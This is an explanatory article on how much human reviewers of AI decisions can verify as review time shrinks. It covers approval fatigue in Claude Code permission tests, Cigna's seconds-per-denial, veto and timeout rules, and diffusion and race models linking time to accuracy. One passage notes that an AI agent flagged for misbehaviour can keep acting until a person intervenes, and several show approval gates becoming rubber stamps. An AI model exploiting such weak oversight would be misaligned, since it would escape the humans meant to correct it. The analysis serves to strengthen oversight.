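# How much a human overseer can verify as the time to review AI decisions shrinks

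## What does it mean to verify an AI decision within a time limit?

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks what an AI system recommends and can stop or correct it. Insurers use human review for claims, hospitals for scans, police forces for risk scores, and software companies for the commands issued by AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations mostly automate decisions to make them faster. The reviewer still needs time to respond. The *decision latency* is the time between the AI system producing a recommendation and the recommendation taking effect. The *review window* is the part of that time that a human reviewer has for one case.

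Suppose a reviewer at a bank sees a payment that an AI system recommends releasing. The reviewer has ten seconds and two buttons, "approve" and "reject". The recommendation is either right (the payment is legitimate) or wrong (it is a fraud), so the ten seconds can end in four ways. Take a thousand such payments and let the AI system be wrong about 20 of them, which makes the *AI error rate*, the share of recommendations that are wrong before any review, 2%. A careful reviewer might produce these invented counts:

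| | Recommendation right (980) | Recommendation wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | 931 legitimate payments go out | 5 frauds go out |
| Reviewer rejects | 49 legitimate payments stop | 15 frauds stop |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects, here 49 of 980, or 5%.

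A reviewer who approves all thousand payments without reading anything is right 98% of the time and catches no fraud. The careful reviewer stops three frauds in four but is right on only about 946 payments, or 94.6%. The AI's right recommendations outnumber its wrong ones by 49 to 1, so the careful reviewer's low false rejection rate adds more errors than the high catch rate removes. Whether the careful reviewer is worth having depends on the cost of each kind of error, which accuracy leaves out. Stopping 15 frauds justifies 49 needless rejections if a fraud costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a wrongly stopped payment.

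How often overseers agree with the AI system is no better as a measure of verification. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. Officers could reach that figure by checking every case and finding the tool right 95% of the time, or by hardly ever checking.

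Planting known errors is more informative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, which could just mean that nearly all of them are harmless. But when Anthropic had one request replaced with a clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Some caution is warranted because Anthropic published this result in support of replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, and the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake. Anthropic also did not report how often the same testers rejected harmless commands.

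A catch rate means little without the false rejection rate. A reviewer who rejects one case in twenty at random will catch 5% of the wrong recommendations and reject 5% of the good ones, without verifying anything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to this problem, a framework from psychology for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. It separates a reviewer's general tendency to approve from the reviewer's *sensitivity*, which is how well they tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Someone who rejects at random and someone who approves everything both have a sensitivity of zero. A reviewer who merely becomes stricter will catch more errors but also reject more good recommendations, with no gain in sensitivity.

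### Where the time limit comes from

A reviewer can end up with ten seconds per case for different reasons. Sometimes events impose a hard deadline. A pilot must accept or refuse a flight computer's plan before the aircraft reaches the point where the plan begins, and a missile crew must decide before the incoming object arrives. Hiring more reviewers does not increase the time available, but starting the review earlier might.

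In other cases the limit is a throughput quota, which management sets and can change. PNHP, a campaign group of American doctors, reposted an investigation reporting that the health insurer Cigna's internal dashboards in early 2022 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorization, the insurer's advance approval of an expensive treatment. Most drug requests had two to five minutes. The company's medical directors complained to a colleague that they could not do the cases well in four minutes. The EDPS describes a cruder quota in Robodebt, the Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that issued debt notices to welfare recipients by matching income records. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded the number issued, and many employees processed them without proper review.

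The reviewer can also choose the pace. Claude Code sets no time limit on a permission request, so the user may study it for an hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for users' tendency to stop paying close attention to what they approve when an agent keeps asking. In Anthropic's usage figures, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, which suggests that approval fatigue depends on the kind of request. Some of that gap must come from plans being unwelcome more often, so the gap alone is weak evidence about attention. It does show that a low rejection rate for one kind of request does not necessarily carry over to another.

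Any of these explanations could account for a log that records ten seconds per case, and they call for different remedies. More time will help the medical director with a four-minute quota. It will do little for a programmer who already had as long as they liked, and it won't help a reviewer who lacks the ability to judge the case. Someone who cannot read a head scan will miss the bleed that the AI system missed, however much time they have.

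### Queue arithmetic

A quota sets a maximum average review time, which can be calculated without timing reviewers. For a reviewer who handles cases one at a time, it is 3,600 seconds divided by the number of cases required per hour. At ten seconds per case, a reviewer can finish at most 360 cases an hour. At four minutes, which *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives as the typical time court staff spend on a default judgment (a ruling against a party who did not respond to a lawsuit), the maximum is 15.

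ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that one Cigna medical director signed 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. Cigna's software flagged claims that did not match a list of medical procedures and the diagnoses for which the company would pay, and a company doctor signed the denials. The software used a fixed list rather than learning from data, and approving its recommendation meant refusing the patient's claim, but the time per decision is calculated the same way as for a system that learns. Those two months contained 41 weekdays. Working eight hours each weekday, with no breaks or other duties, the director would have had 1,180,800 seconds, or a little under ten seconds per denial.

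The real figure was probably far below ten seconds. The average in internal documents was 1.2 seconds per case across more than 300,000 denials in two months, and a former Cigna doctor described signing denials in batches, fifty in about ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said the system existed to speed up the payment of claims, and disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Even on the most generous reading, ten seconds per claim remains the upper limit. Cigna would have needed about 25 full-time doctors instead of one to give each of those 121,000 claims the four minutes its dashboards listed for a prior authorization.

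The same constraint applies whenever an AI system's output grows and the number of reviewers does not. If ten times as many cases arrive, reviewers can spend a tenth of the time on each, leave most of them waiting, or let some through unreviewed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users of AI agents already face this constraint because agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Waiting does not by itself improve the review. A case that sits in a queue for three hours before a person reviews it for ten seconds has a long decision latency but a short review window.

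### Approving, vetoing and auditing

The harm from a short window also depends on what happens when the reviewer does not answer in time. Under *approval*, the action waits for the reviewer's yes, so nothing happens without an answer. Under a *veto*, the action goes ahead unless the reviewer stops it. In an *audit*, the action has already taken effect when the reviewer sees it, and it stands if the reviewer does not respond.

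A request for approval can work as a veto in practice if the agent proceeds when no one replies. HiveMQ's platform, on which companies run agents with access to industrial equipment, lets customers choose whether an agent continues, skips the action for now, or cancels it when a request for human input times out. According to the platform's documentation, *Set Human Oversight*, the default is to continue after five minutes, as if a person had approved. For high-impact actions such as stopping a production line, HiveMQ recommends a "controlled" setting, in which the agent does not act if no one replies.

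The choice of timeout rule can matter more than the reviewer's skill. Suppose the bank's reviewer reaches only half of the payments in time, still with a 75% catch rate and a 5% false rejection rate on those. Under a veto, the unreviewed half goes out, so the overall catch rate falls to 37.5% and the false rejection rate to 2.5%. Under approval, the unreviewed half stays blocked, which raises the catch rate to 87.5% but also raises the false rejection rate to 52.5%, so the bank is holding up more than half of its legitimate payments. A bank that requires approval will then be under heavy pressure to speed up its reviewers or switch to a veto.

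That pressure can make approval weak in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls control by approval the strongest and slowest form, but adds that it degrades into rubber-stamping under high throughput. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) holds that a gate people pass routinely supplies no oversight at all. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says that if approvals are pro forma, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states.

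The sharpest criticism of vetoes concerns weapons, where the stakes are highest. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* call it unacceptable for software to select a target and give a person only a short time to object. The guidelines also reject systems that attack only if a person approves the target, on the ground that operators come to accept the computer's choice as correct and stop looking for contrary information.

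Reviewers who audit a sample of past decisions can take as long as they need. An audit can prevent later errors, but it cannot check a decision before it takes effect. The EDPS notes that the harm may already have happened by the time of the review, and that errors in cases outside the sample may never come to light. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a further problem with AI agents under the name "time-to-review-and-patch". After an automatic monitor correctly flags an agent's misbehaviour, the agent can go on acting until a person deals with it, and a surge of flags could lengthen that delay until the response comes too late.

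### Too little time and automation bias

People often attribute hasty approvals to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. It causes two types of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because an automated checklist recommended it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a pilot on autopilot might miss a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows.

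*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person does not consult contrary evidence that is readily accessible. In the strong form, the person knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. Both forms require that contrary evidence was within reach, so the paper concludes that an error is not automation bias if the operator had no reasonable chance to check, for instance because of an impossible workload. Its example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to generate lists of targets. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some targets. To the extent that they lacked the time to verify, the paper attributes the wrongful deaths to misuse of the system rather than to bias in the analysts.

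Bias and lack of time are harder to separate in practice than in the definition. The EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure may itself make people rely on the machine, so both can contribute to the same hurried approval. The distinction is still worth keeping, because calling every missed error a bias blames the reviewer even when there were too many cases to check in the time available.

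It is still unclear how short the review window can get before an approval stops being a check, and whether one number of seconds could apply to every case. A single number seems doubtful because, as the EDPS points out, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving may take less time than judging whether the same photograph shows a traffic offence.

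## How do sequential-sampling models turn review time into accuracy?

Sequential-sampling models describe deciding as gathering evidence over time until one answers. Psychologists have fitted them for about half a century to quick laboratory choices, such as whether a string of letters is a word. The models predict both how often people answer correctly and how long they take, so they can be used to estimate how a reviewer's accuracy depends on the time allowed for review. The best known is the diffusion model, which Ratcliff developed in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (1978) to explain how people recognise items they have recently studied.

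### Adding up noisy evidence

The bank's reviewer looks at a payment and notices things one after another: the payee is new, the amount is ordinary, the customer has paid abroad before. Each observation counts a little for or against the AI's recommendation, and some are misleading. The diffusion model adds them all into one running total, which favours "approve" when positive and "reject" when negative.

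If the recommendation is right, the total rises by v per second on average. If it is wrong, the total falls by v per second. This v is the *drift rate*, the average speed at which the reviewer gathers evidence about whether the AI is right. It is high for an expert looking at a clumsy fraud and zero for someone who cannot make sense of the case. Random noise of size s also pushes the total up and down, so for a second or two a reviewer may have more evidence against a legitimate payment than for it. Over a very short time dt, the total x changes by

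dx = ±v dt + s dW

where dW is random noise with mean zero and variance dt.

Adding evidence up in this way has a statistical basis. If new payees are three times as common among fraudulent payments as among legitimate ones, seeing one should triple the odds of fraud, which is the same as adding log 3 to the logarithm of the odds. The sequential probability ratio test adds up observations like this and stops when the total crosses a limit. Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed it independently during the Second World War. Alan Turing's group at Bletchley Park used it against the German navy's Enigma code, according to *Optimizing reward rate in two alternative choice tasks* (Moehlis, Brown and colleagues, 2004).

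When the observations become very small and very frequent, the test turns into the diffusion model. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) uses this link to show that no other way of using the same evidence makes fewer errors than the diffusion model in a fixed time, or reaches a given accuracy faster on average. The model is a generous description of a human reviewer because it assumes that the reviewer weighs every observation correctly and forgets none.

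The reviewer gathers evidence during only part of the review window. Opening the case, taking in the screen and pressing a button take up *non-decision time*, which adds no evidence. The rest of the window is the *evidence time*, t.

The units of evidence are arbitrary, because doubling the drift rate, the noise and the amount of evidence required leaves every prediction unchanged. Researchers therefore usually set the noise, s, to 1. *Semantic influences on object detection* explains that the drift rate can then be read as a signal-to-noise ratio.

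### When a deadline ends the review

Suppose the window closes after evidence time t, and the reviewer gives whichever answer the total favours at that moment. By then drift has moved the total by vt on average, and noise has scattered it with a standard deviation of s√t. The noise grows more slowly than the drift because random errors partly cancel. The probability of a correct answer is

accuracy = Φ(v√t / s)

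where Φ(z) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

A reviewer with no leaning towards either answer is equally accurate on right and wrong recommendations. The catch rate then equals the accuracy, and the false rejection rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

The same quantities give the reviewer's sensitivity, which signal detection theory measures as *d-prime*. It is the distance between the average total for right recommendations (+vt) and the average total for wrong ones (−vt), counted in standard deviations:

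d-prime = 2v√t / s

D-prime grows with the square root of evidence time, so doubling it takes four times as much evidence time. A reviewer who gathers evidence half as fast as a colleague also needs four times as long to match the colleague's accuracy. If v is zero, accuracy is 50% and d-prime is zero however long the window is.

### Why more time stops helping

These formulas imply, implausibly, that any reviewer whose drift rate is even slightly above zero would become almost perfect given enough time. Ratcliff avoided this by letting the drift rate vary from case to case, with mean v and standard deviation η. Some frauds look just like ordinary payments, and on those the drift rate may be close to zero. It may even point toward the wrong answer, in which case looking longer makes the reviewer more sure of that answer.

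Variation in drift adds a second source of scatter. Noise contributes s²t to the variance of the total and case-to-case variation contributes η²t², so

d-prime = 2vt / √(s²t + η²t²)

The noise term dominates in a short review, and extra time helps nearly as much as before. As the review gets longer, the variation term comes to dominate and d-prime levels off at 2v/η. Accuracy is Φ(d-prime/2), so it levels off at Φ(v/η). D-prime reaches 71% of its ceiling when the evidence time equals s²/η².

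Ratcliff checked the formula against an experiment by Adam Reed, who gave people one, two or four letters to remember and then showed them a test letter. They had to answer as soon as they got a signal, which came between 7 milliseconds and 4.1 seconds after the test letter appeared. Sensitivity rose steeply and then levelled off, at a d-prime of about 3.2 when there was one letter to remember. Ratcliff set the maximum sensitivity to match the data, but had already fixed s and η when fitting other experiments. The shape of the curve was therefore a stricter test, and it matched the data closely. With those values of s and η, s²/η² is only about 0.2 seconds.

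Reviewing a payment is much slower than recognising a letter. The table below uses invented values for a task like payment review, with a drift rate of 0.5, noise of 1 and a non-decision time of 1 second. One column assumes that every case is equally clear (η = 0), and the other assumes that clarity varies between cases (η = 0.5).

| Review window | Evidence time | Accuracy if cases are equally clear (d-prime) | Accuracy if cases vary (d-prime) |
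|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0 s | 50% (0) | 50% (0) |
| 2 s | 1 s | 69% (1.0) | 67% (0.9) |
| 5 s | 4 s | 84% (2.0) | 76% (1.4) |
| 10 s | 9 s | 93% (3.0) | 80% (1.7) |
| 60 s | 59 s | over 99.9% (7.7) | 83% (1.9) |
| No limit | – | 100% | 84% (2.0) |

The percentages depend on the invented values, but the pattern of accuracy falling faster as the window shrinks is more general. For the reviewer with varied cases, cutting the window from 10 seconds to 5 lowers accuracy by only 4 percentage points, while cutting it from 5 to 2 lowers it by 9. At 1 second, non-decision time uses up the whole window and the reviewer is guessing. Extending the window from 10 seconds to a minute raises this reviewer's accuracy by 3 points, which few organisations would think worth six times the labour.

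The careful bank reviewer in the earlier example caught 75% of frauds and wrongly rejected 5% of legitimate payments, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 2.3. With the table's values, 5.4 seconds of evidence time would be enough to reach that if all cases were equally clear. If cases vary in clarity, no amount of time would be enough, because d-prime cannot exceed 2.0. At that ceiling, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate payments would catch 64% of frauds. Doing better would require a higher drift rate or less variation between cases, perhaps through training or better information on the screen.

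Forgetting also limits accuracy. Bogacz and colleagues analyse a version of the model in which old evidence fades, so the total settles around a fixed level instead of growing. If evidence in the table's example faded by a quarter per second, accuracy would level off at about 92%, even if all cases were equally clear. A reviewer who must remember details from several screens might reach this limit, though notes or a side-by-side display could presumably raise it.

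### When the reviewer chooses when to stop

A programmer approving an AI agent's command in Claude Code has no deadline. The diffusion model represents such a decision with two *thresholds*, at +a and −a. The reviewer approves when the total reaches +a and rejects when it reaches −a, so the threshold is the amount of evidence that the reviewer requires before responding. With a neutral starting point, the error probability and the average decision time are

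error probability = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.

The error formula follows from the sequential probability ratio test. When the total reaches a, the evidence favours the chosen answer by odds of exp(2va/s²) to 1, and the formula converts those odds into a probability of error. The time formula follows from the error formula. The total ends at a when the reviewer is right and at −a when the reviewer is wrong, so the average distance travelled towards the correct threshold is a × (1 − 2 × error probability), which equals a tanh(va/s²). Dividing this distance by the average speed, v, gives the average time.

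If all cases are equally clear and the drift rate and noise are those in the table, a threshold of 1 gives 73% accuracy after an average of 0.9 seconds of evidence time. A threshold of 2 gives 88% after 3.0 seconds, and a threshold of 3 gives 95% after 5.4 seconds.

The reviewer who chooses when to stop, and averages 3.0 seconds of evidence time, is 88% accurate. If a timer cut off every review at 3.0 seconds, accuracy would be 81%. The reviewer who can choose does better by stopping early when the evidence happens to be one-sided and using the time saved on cases where it is balanced. A manager who needs a certain number of cases per hour would therefore get more accurate reviews, at least in this model, by setting an hourly total than by putting the same countdown on every case.

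Rewarding reviewers for their hourly total of correct answers can encourage them to rush. In their analysis of "reward rate", Moehlis and colleagues calculate which threshold gives the most correct answers per unit of time. If right and wrong recommendations are equally common, the next case appears immediately and errors carry no penalty, the best threshold with the table's values is about 0.24. The reviewer then looks at the evidence for about a twentieth of a second on average and is right 56% of the time. More careful review would raise accuracy but produce fewer correct answers per hour. If each error instead took up a minute of the reviewer's time, the best threshold would give 97% accuracy after about 6 seconds of looking at the evidence. People in laboratory tasks, however, often favour accuracy even when it lowers their earnings.

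Review time is also a poor sign of ability. A reviewer who cannot judge the cases has a drift rate of zero but still reaches a threshold eventually, because noise alone carries the total there. With a threshold of 2, this takes 4.0 seconds on average, a second longer than the competent reviewer needs, and the answer is right half the time. In a log of review times, the reviewer who cannot judge the cases would therefore look more diligent than the competent one.

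### A race between "approve" and "reject"

The diffusion model treats evidence for approving as evidence against rejecting. In *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, Brown and Heathcote (2008) propose the linear ballistic accumulator, which keeps a separate running total for each answer. Each total rises at a constant speed, and the first to reach the threshold determines the answer. A total that starts at k and rises at speed d reaches a threshold b after (b − k)/d seconds. The full response time is this plus non-decision time.

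Errors arise in this model because the starting levels and speeds vary randomly from one case to the next. The model has no moment-to-moment noise.

Suppose an AI system wrongly recommends releasing a fraudulent payment, so "reject" is the correct answer. The reviewer's "approve" total starts at 30 and rises by 20 per second, while the "reject" total starts at 10 and rises by 30 per second. With a threshold of 100, "reject" reaches the threshold after 3.0 seconds, before "approve" would at 3.5, so the reviewer catches the fraud. If the reviewer lowers the threshold to 60, "approve" reaches it after 1.5 seconds, before "reject" would at 1.7. The reviewer then approves the fraudulent payment, although their ability to judge the case has not changed.

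Brown and Heathcote model an external deadline by removing the threshold and choosing whichever total is higher when time runs out. In the example, "approve" leads until the totals cross at 2 seconds, so any shorter evidence time produces the wrong answer. The starting levels matter less as the deadline gets longer. The remaining errors come from cases in which the wrong answer has the higher speed. More time cannot correct these, so accuracy has a ceiling in the race model as well. Brown and Heathcote calculated the model's accuracy for deadlines of up to 1.2 seconds and found the same steep rise and levelling off seen in earlier deadline experiments.

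Errors from the two sources differ in speed. When people hurry, they set the threshold close to the highest starting levels, so an answer that starts high can reach it almost at once. Their errors are then faster than their correct answers. When people are careful, most of their errors come from cases with weak evidence and are slower than their correct answers.

Brown and Heathcote fitted the race model to a 1998 experiment by Ratcliff and Rouder that shows this reversal. Three people judged whether patches of pixels were bright or dark, about 8,000 times each. The experimenters asked for accuracy in some blocks and speed in others, where they displayed "TOO SLOW" after any response longer than 0.55 seconds. Response times more than doubled under accuracy instructions, but accuracy on the easiest patches rose by only about 6 percentage points. The race model reproduced these results with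 the same speeds of accumulation in both conditions, changing only the threshold and the spread of starting levels. One participant's threshold was 673 under accuracy instructions and 181 under speed instructions.

Review times in logs might therefore help explain why a reviewer approves mistakes, although this would need testing on real reviewers. If mistaken approvals are mostly faster than correct ones, the reviewer may be deciding on too little evidence. If they are mostly slower, the cases may be hard to judge, and a higher evidence threshold would help less.

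The race model also extends easily to more than two answers. A reviewer who can approve, reject or pass the case to a colleague would have three totals.

### How people adapt to a deadline

The deadline formula assumes that the reviewer gathers evidence until the last moment. But people tend to answer earlier, on less evidence, because missing the deadline can be worse than being wrong.

*Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* (Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis, 2016) measured this adjustment in 21 people, who judged whether a cloud of dots was moving mostly left or right. The difficulty was set for each person and then held constant. A correct answer earned half a cent and a wrong one cost half a cent. Half of the blocks had no time limit. In the other half, people had 1.4 seconds to answer, and missing the deadline cost them 5 cents, ten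 times as much as an error.

| | No time limit | 1.4-second deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median response time | 1.19 s | 0.70 s |
| Accuracy | 86.8% | 77.8% |
| Responses later than 1.4 s | 38.8% | 0.14% |

Under the deadline, the typical answer came after half of the available time. If the reviewer with a 5-second window in the earlier table also stopped halfway, evidence time would fall from 4 seconds to 1.5, and accuracy on equally clear cases would fall from 84% to 73%. This estimate is rough because it applies a result about 1.4-second choices to a longer task. Still, accuracy figures that assume reviewers use the full window are probably too high.

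Apart from a few hasty guesses, accuracy under the deadline also fell sharply the later a person answered, to an estimated 50.4% at the deadline itself, no better than chance. Some decline is normal, because people take longer over trials with weak evidence and get more of them wrong, but this decline was much steeper than without a time limit. A diffusion model with fixed thresholds could not reproduce it without also predicting many more missed deadlines.

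The model that fitted best added *urgency*, a push towards answering that does not depend on the evidence. Part of it was present from the start of the trial and part grew as the deadline approached. In the race example, if urgency added 20 per second to each total, "approve" would reach the threshold of 100 after 1.75 seconds and "reject" after 1.8, so the fraud would go through.

A threshold that falls over time would affect people's answers in much the same way as added urgency. To tell the two apart, Murphy and colleagues recorded brain activity linked to preparing a hand movement. Under the deadline, preparation was already further along before the dots began to move, but it reached the same level just before the response with or without the deadline. This suggests a fixed threshold with added urgency. The distinction hardly matters for a reviewer's accuracy, because the reviewer needs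 less evidence to answer either way.

The "global gain" in the paper's title is a brain-wide increase in how strongly neurons respond to their inputs, and it is a proposed source of urgency. In a second experiment, with 23 people, pupils were wider under the deadline and dilated more on trials with slower answers. Pupil size is an indirect measure of gain, so this part of the explanation is less certain than the behavioural results.

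Researchers disagree about how common growing urgency is. Several earlier studies found that models with fixed thresholds described human choices well. Murphy and colleagues suggest that those studies penalised slow responses too lightly to produce urgency. However, they also reanalysed two experiments with a 1.5-second deadline and no explicit penalty, and again found accuracy close to chance at the deadline. In one of these, this was true of easy trials as well as hard ones. The estimates rest on the few trials that lasted that long, but if they hold, a reviewer who is still undecided when time runs out may do little better than guess, even on a clear case.

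Participants also lost accuracy on answers that were in no danger of being late, because they became steadily more urgent throughout the trial. They would have earned the most by keeping the required evidence nearly constant and lowering it sharply just before the deadline.

The diffusion model may not be the right explanation of the paper's results. One of the paper's simulations also fit them reasonably well by assuming that people kept very little of the earlier evidence and relied mainly on what they saw at that moment plus growing urgency. If reviewers work like that, longer windows would improve accuracy by less than the square-root formula predicts.

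### What a short window changes

Shortening the review window almost entirely reduces the time for gathering evidence. Non-decision time was only marginally shorter under Murphy and colleagues' deadline, and a reviewer can do little about page-loading time. If non-decision time stays at 1 second, halving a 10-second window cuts evidence time by 56%, from 9 seconds to 4, and halving a 2-second window leaves no evidence time at all. For very short windows, a faster interface may therefore help more than a better-trained reviewer.

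The threshold usually falls as well. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, review experiments in which task difficulty changed the quality of the evidence, while instructions to be fast or accurate changed the amount people required. Ratcliff had earlier shown that moving the thresholds closer together in the memory model made answers about 300 milliseconds faster and raised the error rate from 2% to 18%. In an experiment that paid people for speed instead of accuracy, errors had risen from about 1% to between 10% and 30%.

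The drift rate depends on the case and on the reviewer's skill, and the models usually assume that a deadline doesn't change it. Brown and Heathcote held the speeds of accumulation equal across conditions when they fitted their model, and Murphy and colleagues did the same with the average drift rate. The good fits show that a constant drift rate can explain the results, but not that the rate actually stayed constant. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, warn that manipulations rarely affect only one parameter. They also link the quality of evidence to how much attention a person gives the task. If time pressure makes a reviewer skim or lose their place, the drift rate falls too, and the loss of accuracy is larger than the table shows.

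Changing the review window doesn't necessarily change how much drift varies from case to case, or the ceiling that this variation sets on accuracy. This helps to separate lack of time from lack of ability. If accuracy rises when reviewers get more time, lack of time was at least part of the problem. If accuracy doesn't change, reviewers may have reached their ceiling, or they may not be using the extra time.

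*Starting-point bias* is a head start towards one answer before any evidence arrives. The best head start depends on how often the AI is wrong and what each kind of error costs. A short window need not change its size, but it does change its effect, because less evidence is available to overcome it. With a head start of x₀ towards "approve" and equally clear cases, the catch rate at a deadline is

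catch rate = Φ((vt − x₀) / (s√t))

With the table's values, a head start of 0.5 toward approval lowers the catch rate from 93% to 91% in a 10-second window and from 69% to 50% in a 2-second window. In a 1-second window, the reviewer gathers no evidence to offset the head start and approves every case.

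## When does an approval stop carrying information?

An approval carries information about an AI recommendation only if the reviewer is more likely to approve a right recommendation than a wrong one. An *informative approval* therefore requires

P(approve | AI right) > P(approve | AI wrong)

where the bar means "given that". The left side is 100% minus the false rejection rate and the right side is 100% minus the catch rate, so the test is whether the catch rate exceeds the false rejection rate. Approving everything fails the test, and so does rejecting at random, because the two rates are then equal. Effort does not count: someone who studies every payment for an hour and then approves them all fails too.

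### What an approval does to the probability of error

Passing the test does not mean that an approval is worth much. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of error after approval = odds of error before × (1 − catch rate) / (1 − false rejection rate)

The bank's careful reviewer catches 75% of frauds and wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate payments. Before review, the odds of fraud are 20 to 980, and an approval multiplies them by 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26. That leaves 5 frauds among 936 approved payments, so an approval cuts the probability of fraud from 2% to about 0.5%.

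In Anthropic's Claude Code test, 13.6% of the testers rejected the planted dangerous command. Suppose they rejected harmless commands 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users reject permission requests. Their approvals would then have carried some information, but each would have lowered the odds that a command was dangerous by only 11% (0.864/0.97 ≈ 0.89).

Approvals and rejections can differ greatly in how informative they are. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines language models as overseers, gives the example of an overseer that catches 99% of errors but also rejects 58% of correct recommendations. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, an approval from this overseer would lower the probability of error to about 0.05%. A rejection would raise it only to 3.4%, so nearly all rejected recommendations would be correct.

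*Mutual information* measures how much knowing the reviewer's answer reduces uncertainty about whether the AI is right, averaged over both answers. For the careful bank reviewer, it is 0.046 bits, about a third of the 0.141 bits of uncertainty before the review. It is zero when the catch rate equals the false rejection rate.

Information theory can also measure a reviewer's influence, which is separate from how informative their approval is. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure the human's share of causal responsibility as the fraction of uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's classification is known. A person who ignored the machine and decided by coin toss would have a 100% share, but their decisions would carry no information about whether the machine was right.

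### The best rule for rejecting

How often should a reviewer reject? That depends on the evidence, the AI error rate and the cost of each mistake. The evidence enters as a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observed evidence is if the recommendation is wrong than if it is right. With p as the AI error rate, the odds that the recommendation is wrong are p/(1 − p) times the likelihood ratio. Rejecting is cheaper on average when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a missed error, exceed the cost of a false rejection. The reviewer should therefore reject only if the likelihood ratio is greater than

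β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a missed error)

This is a standard result of signal detection theory, which Douer and Meyer apply to an operator deciding whether a weapon should engage a target. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank ten times as much as a needless rejection. With p at 2%, β is 49/10, or 4.9, so the reviewer should reject a payment only if the evidence is at least 4.9 times as probable for a fraudulent payment as for a legitimate one.

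To turn the rule into a catch rate, signal detection theory treats the evidence against a recommendation as normally distributed, with averages for right and wrong recommendations that lie d-prime standard deviations apart. Measured from the midpoint between those averages, the reviewer should reject when the evidence exceeds lnβ/d-prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives

catch rate = Φ(d-prime/2 − lnβ/d-prime)

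false rejection rate = Φ(−d-prime/2 − lnβ/d-prime)

The rule also determines the best starting-point bias in the diffusion model. When cases are equally clear, this bias shifts the starting point towards "approve" by s² ln β/(2v). For the payment reviewer, with a drift rate of v = 0.5 and noise of s = 1, the shift is about 1.6, regardless of the length of the review window.

The table shows the review window that the rule gives at each of four sensitivity levels. It uses the same invented values as before, including 1 second of non-decision time.

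| D-prime | Window if cases are equally clear | Window if cases vary in clarity | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Probability of error after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 s | 1.3 s | 0.2% | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2 s | 2.3 s | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 5 s | out of reach | 58% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 10 s | out of reach | 83% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

With a 10-second window and equally clear cases, an approval cuts the probability of error to about a sixth of its starting value, but with a 2-second window it barely changes that probability. The reviewer with a d-prime of 1 can tell correct decisions from errors better than chance, but the evidence is seldom strong enough to outweigh the 49-to-1 odds that the AI is right, so they approve 86% of the frauds.

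These reviewers approve similar shares of payments. From the top row to the bottom, their approval rates are 99.97%, 97.9%, 95.3% and 96.3%. An auditor who saw only the last three figures could not tell that one reviewer catches six times as many frauds as another.

Low sensitivity occurs in practice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, a d-prime of about 0.4. The overall d-prime rises to about 0.8 if we include the cases where people agreed with the AI from the start and assume that they kept their answer. At the bank, a reviewer with that sensitivity would catch about 6% of frauds, and an approval would lower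 the probability of error from 2% to 1.9%. The comparison is loose, because many participants were laypeople and the AI systems were wrong in 23% of cases, compared with 2% at the bank. However, the studies were not designed to make reviews very short, so a rushed reviewer may well do worse.

### When approving everything is rational

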